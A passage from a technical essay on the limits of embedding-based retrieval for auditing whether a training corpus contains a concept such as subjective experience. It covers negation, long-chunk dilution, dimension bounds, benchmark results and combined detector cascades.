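Other texts meet the rule only if the reader draws a conclusion: "Owing to a pump fault, patient 14 received the paralysing drug but no anaesthetic. She later repeated two of the surgeon's jokes." The reader has to infer that she must have been conscious during the operation. The text looks like any other surgical incident report, so an embedding model that places it near other texts about surgery has represented its topic correctly.

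The BRIGHT benchmark tests searches of this kind. *QReason* (2026) describes it as a set of 1,384 real queries, in fields from psychology to coding, for which the link between query and relevant document has to be inferred. For the part drawn from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) says that annotators followed the links in good answers and split the linked pages into passages. They then added pages that were on the same topic but did not meet the asker's need, so a model that matches only on topic does badly.

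Researchers usually score BRIGHT by nDCG@10, which gives credit for each relevant document in the first ten results, and more credit the higher it ranks. A perfect ranking scores 100. In a table in *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026), BM25 scores 14.5. Among embedding models built for queries like BRIGHT's, ReasonIR-8B scores 24.4, RaDeR 25.5 and a model with four billion parameters 28.9. The table takes these figures from earlier publications with differing test conditions, so small differences mean little.

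Systems do much better when a language model searches repeatedly and reads what it finds. The best average score in *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) is 53.4, from an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini. Another agent, which uses a language model to reorder its results, scores 52.9, and both are still far from a perfect ranking.

These scores do not measure recall. A relevant document that ranks 300th adds nothing to a BRIGHT score, but an auditor who reads 1,000 results for each query would find it. However, BRIGHT's collections are small, with between 7,900 and 414,000 documents according to *LLM-guided Hierarchical Search for End-to-end Reasoning Intensive Retrieval* (2025). A document that ranks 300th in the largest one would rank about 25 millionth among the 35 billion chunks of a full pretraining corpus, if the same share of texts outranked it.

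### Denials and exclusions

A denial such as "The thermostat registers 19 degrees but has no subjective experience of cold" should be easy to find, because it contains the query's words and is on the same topic, and the word "no" changes the embedding very little.

In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much reversing a document's claim changes its similarity score. They had a language model rewrite documents to support the opposite of an original claim, for example by changing a statement that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal into one that it often remains elevated. In the cleanest cases, the rewriting changed less than 2 percent of a document's characters. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 58 percent of these pairs and a recent model from Jina did so in 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.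 The two scores typically differed by about 0.01 or less.

BM25 scored the original higher in 84 percent of the same kind of pairs. Since BM25 only counts words, the difference must have come from the altered wording and not the altered claim. The queries came from the original topics and may often have given no basis for ranking either version higher, so a rate near 50 percent is not always a mistake. The tiny score differences matter more to an auditor, because with them no cutoff can separate a claim from its denial.

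Semantic search can rank denials of a claim as high as assertions of it. This does no harm if the rule for relevance counts denials, as it probably should for a corpus meant to teach a model nothing about consciousness. But it can hide relevant documents if the rule counts only assertions. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a chatbot never claimed to be conscious, and the logs contain 5,000 statements by the chatbot that it is not. If the search returns the top 1,000 results, these denials can crowd out the one conversation in which the chatbot said it was conscious.

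NevIR tests whether a model can distinguish two documents that differ only in a negation when the query matches only one of them. Each pair of documents has two queries, one for each document, and a model passes only if it ranks the right document first for both. Guessing would pass 25 percent of the pairs, and the original paper, *NevIR* (2023), found that embedding models did worse. This is what one would expect of a model that ignores negation, because it ranks the same document first both times and fails the pair.

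van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models. The embedding models passed between 6.5 and 39 percent of the pairs, and only one of them, GritLM-7B, beat guessing. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large passed 22.6 percent.

Negation in the query causes a different problem. An auditor who wants to leave out philosophy papers might search for "subjective experience, excluding philosophy", but adding the word "philosophy" tends to raise those papers' scores. *ExcluIR* (2024) introduced a benchmark of such queries. *E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) ran its 3,452 queries against 90,406 documents with four embedding models. The document that should have been excluded appeared in the top five for 73 to 89 percent of queries.

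Kim and colleagues reduce this by scoring each document against the excluded topic as well and subtracting a fraction of that score:

new score = s(document, query) − β × s(document, excluded topic)

With β at 0.3, the excluded document appeared in the top five for 39 to 54 percent of queries, and average recall fell by less than one percentage point. With β at 1, the excluded document rarely appeared, but average recall fell from about 94 percent to between 78 and 84 percent.

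Their recall figure is the share of queries for which one known answer reached the top few results, so it does not measure how the penalty affects all the relevant documents in a collection. Kim and colleagues found that the penalty can push down a good answer that merely mentions the excluded topic. In the audit, it could push down a novel in which a frightened student sits through a philosophy lecture. An auditor can avoid this loss by leaving exclusions out of the query and having the judge apply them.

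### One sentence in a long chunk

"The authority raised mooring fees by 4 percent in June. I signed the order and felt sick all afternoon. The new rates apply to vessels over 12 metres." Only the middle sentence is relevant, and a real chunk might contain dozens of others.

Many models embed a chunk by averaging its token vectors, so unrelated text in the chunk can lower the score of a relevant sentence. In a toy example with one vector per sentence, the query and the relevant sentence are both (1, 0), and every sentence about harbour fees is (0, 1). Alone, the relevant sentence has a cosine similarity of 1 with the query. Averaging it with one harbour sentence gives (0.5, 0.5), and the similarity drops to 0.71. With four harbour sentences it is 0.24, and with 19 it is 0.05. In real models, the words of a chunk influence one another before averaging, so their scores may fall less steeply.

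*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested dense retrievers on documents built from Wikipedia text in which annotators had marked the facts. Each test compared the scores of 250 pairs of documents that differed in one respect. The models scored a sentence containing the answer higher on its own than when the rest of its article followed it. They also scored documents higher when that sentence came at the beginning rather than the end. The study reports how consistently one version scored higher but not by how much, so an auditor cannot use the results to calculate how much recall is lost.

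A harsher test targeted several weaknesses at once, using pairs of documents. One document repeated the name in the question and then mentioned it in a sentence that did not answer the question. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. ReasonIR-8B scored the document with the answer higher in 8 percent of pairs and Contriever in 0.4 percent. None of the eight models reached 10 percent. For the query about subjective experience, the equivalent would be a review of an album called *Subjective Experience* outranking the passage about the harbour official's nausea.

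Fayyaz and colleagues built these pairs to make the models fail, and most of the models are small and several years old. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary text, but it does show that a model can score a text with no relevant content above one that has it.

Shorter chunks help with both length and position. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) tested searches for the papers behind scientific claims about *Dictyostelium*, a slime mould. For 350 of the claims, the paper's abstract lacked the evidence. One such paper ranked 54th because its abstract described the organism's development but omitted the specific finding. Adding chunks of the full text raised the average score for these claims from 0.16 to 0.39, still well below the scores for claims that the abstracts supported. A search scores 1 if the paper ranks first,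 0.5 if it ranks second, and 0 if it ranks below tenth. Part of the gain came from searching text that wasn't in the abstracts, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of shorter chunks alone.

### Figures of speech, other languages and code

In a story about a patient waking from a coma, "The lamps were lit and there was somebody home" means that the patient is conscious. Chunking may well remove that context, leaving a sentence about a house. The figurative meaning can then affect the similarity score only if the embedding model learned it from other text or if enough of the hospital scene remains in the chunk.

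The French sentence "Ça me fait mal, et il y a quelqu'un ici pour le sentir" means "It hurts me, and there is someone here to feel it." A model can place this sentence near the English query only if it learned in training to match French with English. Ravfogel and colleagues trained and tested their model only on English, so its good results don't show how well it would work on French. Spiesberger and colleagues found a match with a Chinese comment, which shows that cross-language search can work, but not how often it fails.

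Encoded text is probably the hardest to find. If someone replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, "it hurts" becomes "vg uhegf". The embedding model splits this into fragments that rarely appeared together in its own training data, and the embedding may reflect little more than that the text looks scrambled. Program code is easier to find, but still difficult. A line such as `if damage > 0: self.suffer()` contains a relevant word, but its form and the surrounding code resemble other code from games.

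None of the benchmarks described above tests figurative or encoded instances of a concept, so the size of these losses is unknown. As a small clue, Fayyaz and colleagues found that their models scored a document higher when it used the same form of a name as the query than when it used another form of it, and one model failed to match "Esteban Gomez" with "Estevao Gomes". If a change of spelling lowers the score, a metaphor or a cipher may well lower it more.

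### Whether better embedding models close the gaps

Many of these results come from older models, and newer ones may find what the older ones missed. Some accept instructions, so an auditor could ask for "passages in which someone has an experience, even if no word for it appears". Newer models have also improved at inference. On BRIGHT, the specialised embedding models score up to twice as high as BM25, and the agents nearly four times as high.

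Progress on negation has been slower. In tests by van den Elsen and colleagues, Promptriever, a model designed to respond to instructions, passed 18.1 or 19.7 percent of NevIR's pairs, depending on the version, and the instruction-trained gte-Qwen2-7B passed 19 percent. Both did better than most of the older embedding models, which passed between 6.5 and 11.1 percent, but fell short of the 25 percent expected from guessing. Abrishamchian and colleagues found that Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a newer model than any of these, scored close to chance on a related test.

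Further training on NevIR's examples raised one embedding model's NevIR score to about 50 percent but did not improve its results on ExcluIR. The training also made the model worse at ordinary search, and it began to return passages about the wrong famous people. Stopping the training at a better point prevented much of this damage.

Models that process the query and the document together handle negation far better. OpenAI's o3-mini passed 77.3 percent of NevIR's pairs when van den Elsen and colleagues used it to reorder documents. But Shah and colleagues point out that such a model has to process every document again for each query, which takes too much compute for a whole collection. In practice, it processes only a shortlist from a search that needs less compute.

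A model that improves in one respect may not improve in another. ReasonIR-8B does much better than BM25 on BRIGHT, but it scored the document with the answer higher in only 8 percent of the pairs built by Fayyaz and colleagues. An auditor who chooses a model for its BRIGHT results still has to check how it scores a long chunk that contains a relevant sentence.

### Why a cutoff does not carry over between concepts

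A similarity score below which documents are irrelevant in one audit may not be a safe cutoff in another. The first reason is mathematical. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple models of the kind that recommend films. Such a model gives each user and each film a vector, which is a list of numbers. It predicts a user's interest in a film by multiplying the matching numbers in their vectors and adding the products. Cosine similarity also divides this sum by the product of the vectors' lengths.

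Suppose a user is (2, 3) and two films are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 5 and −1, and the cosine similarity between the films is 0. Multiplying the user's second number by ten and dividing each film's second number by ten changes the user to (2, 30) and the films to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The predictions are still 5 and −1, but the films' cosine similarity is now 0.98. Steck and colleagues prove that under one common training objective both versions are equally good solutions, so the data do not determine the films' cosine similarity.

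The proof by Steck and colleagues covers only linear models, and the cosine similarities are unique under a second common objective. They expect similar or worse problems in deep models but do not demonstrate them. One of their remedies is to train on cosine similarity directly, as Ravfogel and colleagues did for text, which removes the freedom to rescale.

The InfoNCE loss depends only on the differences between a query's scores, so it does not fix their general level. A right passage at 0.8 with wrong ones at 0.5 gives the same loss as a right passage at 0.5 with wrong ones at 0.2. A well-trained model can therefore score good answers at 0.8 for one kind of query and 0.5 for another. A cutoff of 0.6 that works for the first kind would discard every good answer to the second.

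The words used to discuss a concept may also affect its similarity scores. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosine similarity between embeddings from BERT, an older language model, underestimates the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgments. If the same were true of whole passages, which they did not test, texts that use common words such as "feel" and "want" would score lower than equally relevant texts that use rare technical terms. A cutoff chosen for texts about hazardous biology would then be too high for texts about subjective experience.

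None of these studies directly measured how much a safe cutoff varies between concepts, but they give enough reason not to assume that it stays the same. For example, the cutoff of 0.5 to 0.6 that Spiesberger and colleagues suggest for duplicates of exam questions may be far too high for Marta's second plate.

An auditor can estimate how high each kind of example would rank by collecting known examples, embedding them in chunks of realistic length, and comparing their scores with those of a random sample from the corpus. Suppose the encyclopedia entry scores higher than all but one in a million chunks, and the report on patient 14 scores higher than 98 percent of them. In a corpus of 35 billion chunks, about 35,000 would rank above the entry and 700 million above the report. A cutoff low enough to catch the report would send all 700 million to the judge.

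## What a single vector can and cannot retrieve

A judge would have to read 700 million chunks to reach the report on patient 14, but that number depends on the query. Another query vector might rank the report near the top, together with everything else that conveys subjective experience. Such a vector may not exist, however, and if it does, the auditor still has to find it.

For some sets of documents, no query vector ranks all the relevant ones first. Suppose four document vectors lie on a circle at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the ones at 0 and 180 degrees are relevant. Those two point in opposite directions, so their cosine similarities with any query are opposite numbers, such as 0.8 and −0.8. The same is true of the two irrelevant documents. One relevant document therefore always scores zero or less and one irrelevant document always scores zero or more, so no query ranks both relevant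 documents first. With a third dimension, a model could tilt both relevant vectors towards a shared direction, and a query pointing that way would rank them first.

### A lower bound on the number of dimensions

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many dimensions embeddings need if every possible set of k documents is to be the top k for some query. All vectors have length 1, and each relevant document must outscore each irrelevant one by at least 2γ. The margin γ protects the ranking when noise or compression shifts the scores slightly. For n documents in d dimensions, they prove that

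C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents that one can choose from n. The proof takes five steps.

1. Take two different sets, S and T, with their queries u and w. Since the sets have the same size, S contains some document a that T lacks, and T contains some document b that S lacks.
2. Query u scores a at least 2γ above b, and query w scores b at least 2γ above a. Adding the two inequalities gives (u − w) · (a − b) ≥ 4γ.
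3. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and a − b has a length of at most 2. So u − w has a length of at least 2γ, which means that any two queries lie at least 2γ apart.
4. Draw a ball of radius γ around every query. The balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin.
5. In d dimensions, volume grows with the radius to the power d. The small balls together cannot take up more room than the large one, so C(n, k) × γ^d ≤ (1 + γ)^d. Dividing by γ^d gives the bound.

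Taking logarithms gives a minimum number of dimensions, ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ), which Weller and colleagues tabulate for γ = 0.1. A million documents contain 499,999,500,000 pairs, so the numerator is 26.9. The denominator is ln 11, or 2.4. The quotient is 11.2, so retrieving every pair takes at least 12 dimensions.

The number of dimensions required grows quickly with the size of the set. For sets of 100 from the same million documents, the table gives 425 dimensions, and for sets of 1,000 from ten billion documents it gives 7,137. The largest embeddings in research use have about 4,096. A concept such as subjective experience could easily have thousands of relevant documents in a training corpus, so an auditor seems likely to need more dimensions than these embeddings have.

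### The largest possible margin

The figures for sets of 100 and 1,000 assume a margin that is impossible in any number of dimensions. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every set of k documents must be retrievable, the best achievable margin is about 1/(2√k). Bangachev and colleagues require relevant documents to score at least m and irrelevant ones at most −m, so the dividing line is zero for every query, while Weller and colleagues let it vary from query to query. In both papers, the margin is half the gap between the lowest relevant score and the highest irrelevant one.

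Bangachev and colleagues note that fixing the line at zero can change the margin by a constant factor, which leaves some doubt about whether their ceiling applies to the table. A result about the gap itself removes that doubt. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, give its ceiling as

largest gap = n / √(k(n − 1)(n − k))

which is close to 1/√k when n is much larger than k. An averaging argument shows why. Suppose every set of k documents has a query that scores its members at least g above all other documents. That query also scores the average of the members' vectors at least g above the average of the remaining vectors. Since the query has length 1, the two averages must lie at least g apart. But over all possible sets, the mean squared distance between the two averages is at most n² / (k(n − 1)(n − k)). At least one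 set is no better than the mean, so g cannot exceed the square root of that number. The argument holds wherever the dividing line falls.

At γ = 0.1, the table requires a gap of 0.2. The largest possible gap for a set of k documents is about 1/√k, which is 0.2 for 25 documents, 0.1 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000. The table's entries for pairs and sets of ten are therefore meaningful, but no number of dimensions would produce the required gap for its larger sets. With the best possible margin for sets of 1,000, the same formula gives about 4,100 dimensions for ten billion documents instead of 7,137.

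Bangachev and colleagues also prove that coming within a constant factor of the best margin requires on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions, and that this many is enough, where n is the number of documents in the collection and k is the number of relevant ones. Their theorem does not specify the constant multiplier, so the formula shows how the requirement grows but not its exact size. Making the collection ten times larger adds only about 2.3k to k log(n/k), while doubling the number of relevant documents nearly doubles it. The size of a training corpus is therefore a smaller obstacle than the number of relevant documents in it.

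### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT to see whether such limits matter in practice. Each of its 50,000 documents names a fictional person and lists just under 50 things they like. Each of its 1,000 queries is a question such as "Who likes quokkas?" and has exactly two relevant documents. The relevant documents all come from the same set of 46, which has 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

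The task is trivial for a person with a search box, but single-vector models mostly found less than 20 percent of the relevant documents in their top 100 results. BM25, a word-matching formula, scored close to perfect. Even when only the 46 people's documents remained, the best single-vector model placed fewer than 60 percent of the relevant documents in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them in one prompt with all 46 documents.

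BM25 does well because the query and the document use the same word. Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent, to below that of most single-vector models, while a Qwen3 embedding model's score fell by 38.9 percent. An auditor has a similar problem when searching a collection that a word filter has cleaned, because any remaining mentions of the concept are likely to use other words.

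### Geometry or training

Weller and colleagues attribute the failures on LIMIT to embeddings having too few dimensions. Models scored higher with longer embeddings, while training one on similar examples raised its recall in the top ten from near zero to only 2.8 percent. They also ran an experiment without text, adjusting the query and document vectors directly until every pair of documents could be retrieved. They extrapolated from the largest collections that worked in small dimensions to estimate a limit of about four million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

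Several papers from 2026 dispute this explanation. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that five dimensions are enough for LIMIT. In general, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough if each query has at most k relevant documents, regardless of collection size.

In an example with one relevant document per query, the documents are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and document t has the vector (1, t, t²). The query (−8.75, 6, −1) scores document 3 at 0.25, documents 2 and 4 at −0.75, and all others lower. Its three numbers are the coefficients of a polynomial that is positive only between 2.5 and 3.5. With two relevant documents, the polynomial has to rise above zero twice, which takes five coefficients. Scaling the vectors to length 1 doesn't change which scores are positive.

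Nobody could use this arrangement in a real search. The margin that Bangachev and colleagues guarantee for it is (2n)^(−2k) × (2k)^(−1/4), or about 7 × 10⁻²¹ for LIMIT, which is too small for a normal index to represent. The numbering is also unrelated to the documents' content. But a good margin for LIMIT also needs few dimensions. With two relevant documents out of 50,000, k log(n/k) is about 20, and the models in the test had at least 1,024 dimensions.

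The extrapolated limits seem to reflect the optimisation method. In a simpler version of the experiment, Wang and colleagues fixed each query vector at the average of its two document vectors and optimised only the document vectors. This left fewer values to adjust, yet it fitted many more documents, and the number grew exponentially with the dimension. Bangachev and colleagues replaced the InfoNCE loss with a sigmoid-based loss, and the optimisation succeeded in much smaller dimensions.

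S and colleagues trace the failures to a mismatch between LIMIT and the models' training. Few real documents are long lists of unrelated likes, and the models' measure of similarity doesn't match the rule that one shared item makes a document relevant. Giving the test simpler and more distinct items raised recall in the top ten only from about 1 percent to about 3 percent. Further training on part of LIMIT raised that recall to about 40 percent, and the model then ranked every relevant document in its top 50.

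That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the training and test queries probably drew on the same 46 people. A model could then do well just by learning to rank those people above everyone else. It would find all the relevant documents in the top 50 and about 22 percent of them in the top ten. The overlap may also explain why Weller and colleagues, who created their training examples separately, saw so little improvement. A model trained on LIMIT found none of the relevant documents in the top 100 when S and colleagues tested it on the version with simpler items. Training on LIMIT also cut the model's recall in the top 100 on MS MARCO, an ordinary search test, from 63 to 38 percent.

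Geometry does limit some other tasks. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs queries and documents for which one vector per text would need exponentially many numbers to rank all the relevant documents first, while several vectors per text would need far fewer. On the paper's benchmark, ANDOR, further training improved single-vector models only slightly.

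Longer embeddings don't reliably solve the problem either. In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) trained models from two families with embeddings of 32 to 28,672 numbers. On searches like those in the training data, longer embeddings kept helping, but by less and less. On unfamiliar kinds of search, the effect was harder to predict, and longer embeddings did worse on some tasks. An auditor's query about subjective experience is probably closer to the unfamiliar kind.

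### How far trained models fall short of the best query

The most direct evidence comes from *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026). The paper keeps the document embeddings fixed, measures how good the best possible vector for each query would be, and compares it with the vector produced by a trained query encoder, the model that embeds the query.

To find a good vector, they used a method called a ranking SVM (support vector machine). It receives the embeddings and the list of relevant documents, and looks for a vector x such that

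x · (p − q) ≥ 1

for every relevant document p and irrelevant document q. If no vector satisfies all of these conditions, the method allows some violations but penalises them. Wikum and colleagues then counted how many of the relevant documents ranked at the top, with the cutoff set to the number of relevant documents. Because a still better vector might exist, this recall is a lower bound on what the embeddings allow.

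They tested 20 datasets of up to about 523,000 documents, with embeddings from DistilBERT, a small older model, and from Qwen3-Embedding-4B. On 17 of the 20, the best vectors averaged more than 95 percent recall with both models. Trained encoders did far worse on queries held back from training, exceeding 50 percent recall on only three datasets. The table gives results for LIMIT and for the reasoning searches of BRIGHT, averaged over its 12 categories.

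| Test and embedding model | Best vectors for held-out queries | Trained encoder, training queries | Trained encoder, held-out queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BRIGHT, DistilBERT | 97.6% | 95.7% | 14.8% |
| BRIGHT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 98.1% | 98.2% | 24.5% |
| LIMIT, DistilBERT | 100% | 43.9% | 4.5% |
| LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 100% | 100% | 6.8% |

The encoders had mostly memorised their training queries. On LIMIT, the larger model found 6.8 percent of the relevant documents, only slightly more than the 4.3 percent expected from picking two people at random from the right group of 46.

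These results may overstate the task's difficulty. Each BRIGHT category supplied only 53 to 135 training queries, which is very few for learning a general rule, and Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that better training might narrow the gap. However, an auditor rarely has more examples than that.

The clearest exception to the high ceiling is trec-covid, a collection of 171,332 documents with a median of 529 relevant ones per query. The best vectors for held-out queries reached 49 percent recall with DistilBERT's 768 dimensions and 74 percent with Qwen3's 2,560. With k = 529 and n = 171,332, k log(n/k) is about 3,100, which is more dimensions than either model has. The comparison is rough because the formula omits a constant and applies to retrieving every possible set of k documents, not one particular set. Two other datasets also fell below 95 percent. One was BRIGHT's Stack Overflow category,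 which averages about four relevant documents per query, so large sets are not the only cause.

### A search rule that is easy to state and hard to learn

Wikum and colleagues also prove that common training methods can fail to find a good query encoder even when one exists. In their artificial task, a query is a selection of keywords from a vocabulary of P words, and each document has a short binary code. A hidden rule turns the query into a code, in which each digit depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of words from a secret group. The relevant documents are those whose codes exactly or nearly match the query's code. Changing one keyword, say from "insulated" to "lightweight" in a search for a waterproof jacket, can therefore change the relevant documents completely.

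A small neural network can apply this rule with perfect recall. But a learner that sees the training data only through approximate averages over many examples needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with P to do better than returning random documents. The theorem covers the standard way of training neural networks, which adjusts the model using averages over batches, if the batches and the numerical precision meet certain conditions.

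A learner that can examine examples one at a time avoids the barrier, because it can work out the rule from about 2P examples with ordinary algebra. Wikum and colleagues call the construction contrived, and nothing suggests that "subjective experience" behaves like an odd-or-even rule. Similar documents are normally relevant to two similar queries about fear. The held-out results give an auditor stronger evidence of a problem than the theorem does.

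### Whether some documents are out of reach of every query

Shah and colleagues describe "hidden documents" that cannot be the nearest neighbour of any query vector. If ordinary semantic search had such documents, it could not show that a concept is absent, because the one remaining relevant document might be hidden.

Hidden documents can exist when the search ranks by the plain inner product, which is cosine similarity without dividing by the vectors' lengths. For example, if three documents are at (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, −3), a fourth at (1, 1) equals 4/9 of the first plus 4/9 of the second plus 1/9 of the third. Its score for any query is therefore a weighted average of the other three scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them, so the fourth document never ranks first on its own.

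Cosine similarity removes the problem. A query in the direction (1, 1) scores 1 with the fourth document, 0.71 with the first and second, and −1 with the third. In any collection of distinct vectors of length 1, every document can be ranked first, because its own vector, used as a query, scores 1 with it and less than 1 with every other document. Exact copies tie, and an approximate index can still fail to reach a document.

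This guarantee that some vector ranks a document first doesn't ensure that an auditor can type a query that produces such a vector. The vector known to work is the document's own embedding, which the auditor could produce only by already having the text. A relevant document can therefore rank far below the cutoff for every query the auditor thinks of writing, even though some vector would retrieve it.

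### What changes when the auditor needs only one concept

An auditor needs only one set of documents to be retrievable, the set that meets the decision rule. The bounds for all sets are little help in determining whether a particular set is among the impossible ones, and Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which kinds of combination a model will fail on. A single query could retrieve thousands of documents with a large gap if a model placed all text about subjective experience in one tight cluster, but this is unlikely because encyclopedia entries, novels and surgical reports read so differently.

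Filtering changes the problem by reducing the number of relevant documents. An unfiltered corpus may contain thousands of them, and perhaps, as with trec-covid, no single vector ranks them all ahead of the irrelevant text. After a good filter, only a few may remain. The geometry is then easy, since k log(n/k) is only about 24 for one document among 35 billion chunks. The auditor must still find the right query, without a list of relevant documents for training a ranking SVM.

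The auditor can also accept an imperfect ranking and have the judge read further down the list. How far depends on how well the scores separate. S and colleagues measure this with

G = (average relevant score − average irrelevant score) / standard deviation of irrelevant scores

On LIMIT, the scores of irrelevant documents roughly followed a bell curve. If that held for a corpus of 35 billion chunks, about 35 irrelevant chunks would outrank a typical relevant one at G = 6, and about 1.1 million would at G = 4. These estimates depend on the extreme end of the curve, where real scores may depart from it, so an auditor should measure the ranks directly.

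When S and colleagues mixed a million MS MARCO passages into SciFact, a test with about 5,000 scientific abstracts, single-vector recall in the top ten results fell by roughly 20 percent. An auditor who measures recall on a small labelled sample at a fixed number of results will therefore overestimate recall on the whole corpus.

### Several queries, or a classifier trained on the embeddings

Several queries can retrieve a set that no single query can. In the circle example, one query at 0 degrees and another at 180 degrees each rank one relevant document first, and the judge reads both results. For subjective experience, separate queries could target denials, diary entries, scenes in fiction and medical reports, each with its own cutoff, so that no query has to separate the whole concept from the rest of the corpus.

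Adding a query helps only if it finds relevant documents that the other queries missed. Two queries that each find half of the relevant documents would together find 75 percent if their misses were independent. Two paraphrases of the same question probably miss many of the same documents, so adding the second may help very little.

An auditor can train a classifier on the embeddings instead of putting the concept into words. The auditor labels some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the computer looks for a vector w and a number b such that w · x + b is positive when x is the embedding of a relevant document and negative otherwise. The vector w acts as a query, with −b as its cutoff. A linear classifier therefore has the same geometric limits as any other single query vector, as in the circle example, but it can find a vector that no wording of the query would have produced. The ranking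 SVM is a classifier of this type trained on all the correct answers.

A classifier trained on only some of the relevant documents can look much more accurate than it is. In 2,560 dimensions, a linear classifier can perfectly separate up to 2,561 documents in almost any arrangement, even if their labels are random. A perfect score on 2,000 training documents therefore doesn't show that it has learned the concept. The auditor has to test it on documents left out of training, which should include types of text that the training examples lacked. If all the relevant examples are diary entries and philosophy papers, the auditor can test on scenes from novels to see whether the classifier has learned the concept or only the style.

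A nonlinear classifier, such as a small neural network, can match embeddings in several separate regions, much as a group of queries does. Ordinary nearest-neighbour indexes cannot run it, so it has to be applied to every embedding in the collection. An audit that uses exact search already scans every embedding, so the classifier doesn't require an extra pass.

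## Combining several detectors and a language-model judge

No query or classifier can recover information that is missing from the embeddings it uses. If the embedding of the report on patient 14 captures little more than that it describes a surgical incident, nothing computed from that embedding can show that the patient was awake. An auditor can add detectors that process the text in other ways and have a language-model judge check everything the detectors return.

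### What other detectors find and miss

Exact string search finds every occurrence of a phrase. It often uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the collection in alphabetical order of the text that follows. A program finds the phrase by repeatedly halving this list, which takes about 43 steps for six trillion tokens. An empty result proves that the phrase is absent from the indexed text. An auditor who suspects a particular cipher can also search for encoded text, such as "vg uhegf" ("it hurts" in ROT13), some of which embeddings would probably miss. Exact search misses synonyms, translations and misspellings. If a word filter has already run, searching for the words on its list finds nothing.

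BM25, the word-matching formula, gives rare words more weight. A word found in one document in 100,000 gets a weight of about 11.5, and a word found in one document in ten gets 2.3. BM25 can therefore pick out one technical term in a chunk about something else, and it scored close to perfect on LIMIT. But it misses text that uses a synonym instead of the search term.

A multi-vector model such as ColBERT keeps one vector per token instead of one per chunk. For each query token, it takes the highest similarity with any document token, then adds up these maxima. In the toy example of the harbour official, averaging the relevant sentence with 19 others lowered its score from 1 to 0.05, whereas taking the maximum would leave it at 1. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki, 2026) argues that single vectors lose evidence that rests on one token, such as a negation, a name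 or a number. The paper's filter for biomedical abstracts, which uses ColBERT-style scoring among other changes, needed 1,890 calls to a large language model per query, compared with 3,468 for an earlier system based on single vectors.

The main drawback of multi-vector models is storage. At 128 numbers per token and two bytes per number, six trillion tokens take up about 1.5 petabytes, five times as much as the single vectors. A multi-vector model probably still misses the passage about Marta's second plate, because no token in it is close to a word for grief.

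A classifier can also be a small language model trained on labelled documents. It processes the words of the text in order, so it can learn that "no subjective experience" is a denial. It misses kinds of text that were absent from its training examples. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* combined a blocklist of terms with a classifier. If an auditor reran such a filter on the documents it had kept, it would flag nothing, whatever those documents contained.

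A different kind of label comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Many features respond to a recognisable property, such as pain or sarcasm, and another model can label each one from the texts that activate it. The auditor searches the labels and retrieves the texts that activated the matching features. A feature for grief might respond to Marta's second plate if the language model inferred her grief while reading. The method misses concepts that have no feature or whose features have misleading labels. It also requires running a language model over the whole collection.

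### The recall of a union

If one detector finds 80 percent of the relevant documents, another finds 70 percent, and their misses are independent, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent and find the other 94 percent.

Shared blind spots lower this figure. Suppose that 15 of 100 relevant documents are scenes whose meaning the reader has to infer, and both detectors miss all 15. The first detector finds 80 of the other 85 and the second finds 70. If their misses are independent among those 85, they have about one miss in common (85 × 5/85 × 15/85 ≈ 0.9). Together they find about 84 documents instead of 94, and adding more detectors with the same blind spot cannot raise the total above 85.

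An auditor should therefore choose a second detector that finds documents the first one misses, even if its recall is poor. In this example, a third detector that found only ten of the 100 documents, all of them inferred scenes, would raise the combined total from 84 to 94. Auditors can also use the overlap between detectors to estimate how many documents all the detectors missed, a method called capture-recapture, but the estimate is too low if the detectors tend to miss the same documents.

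### How a cascade sets its cutoff

Each detector also returns irrelevant text, and a good judge takes a lot of compute to run. A cascade reduces the number of documents to judge by first scoring them all with a model that needs less compute. It rejects documents that score below a lower cutoff, accepts those above an upper cutoff, and sends the rest to the judge. Only the lower cutoff can cause the cascade to reject a relevant document without sending it to the judge. An auditor can drop the upper cutoff and send everything above the lower one to the judge, since a single confirmed hit disproves the absence claim.

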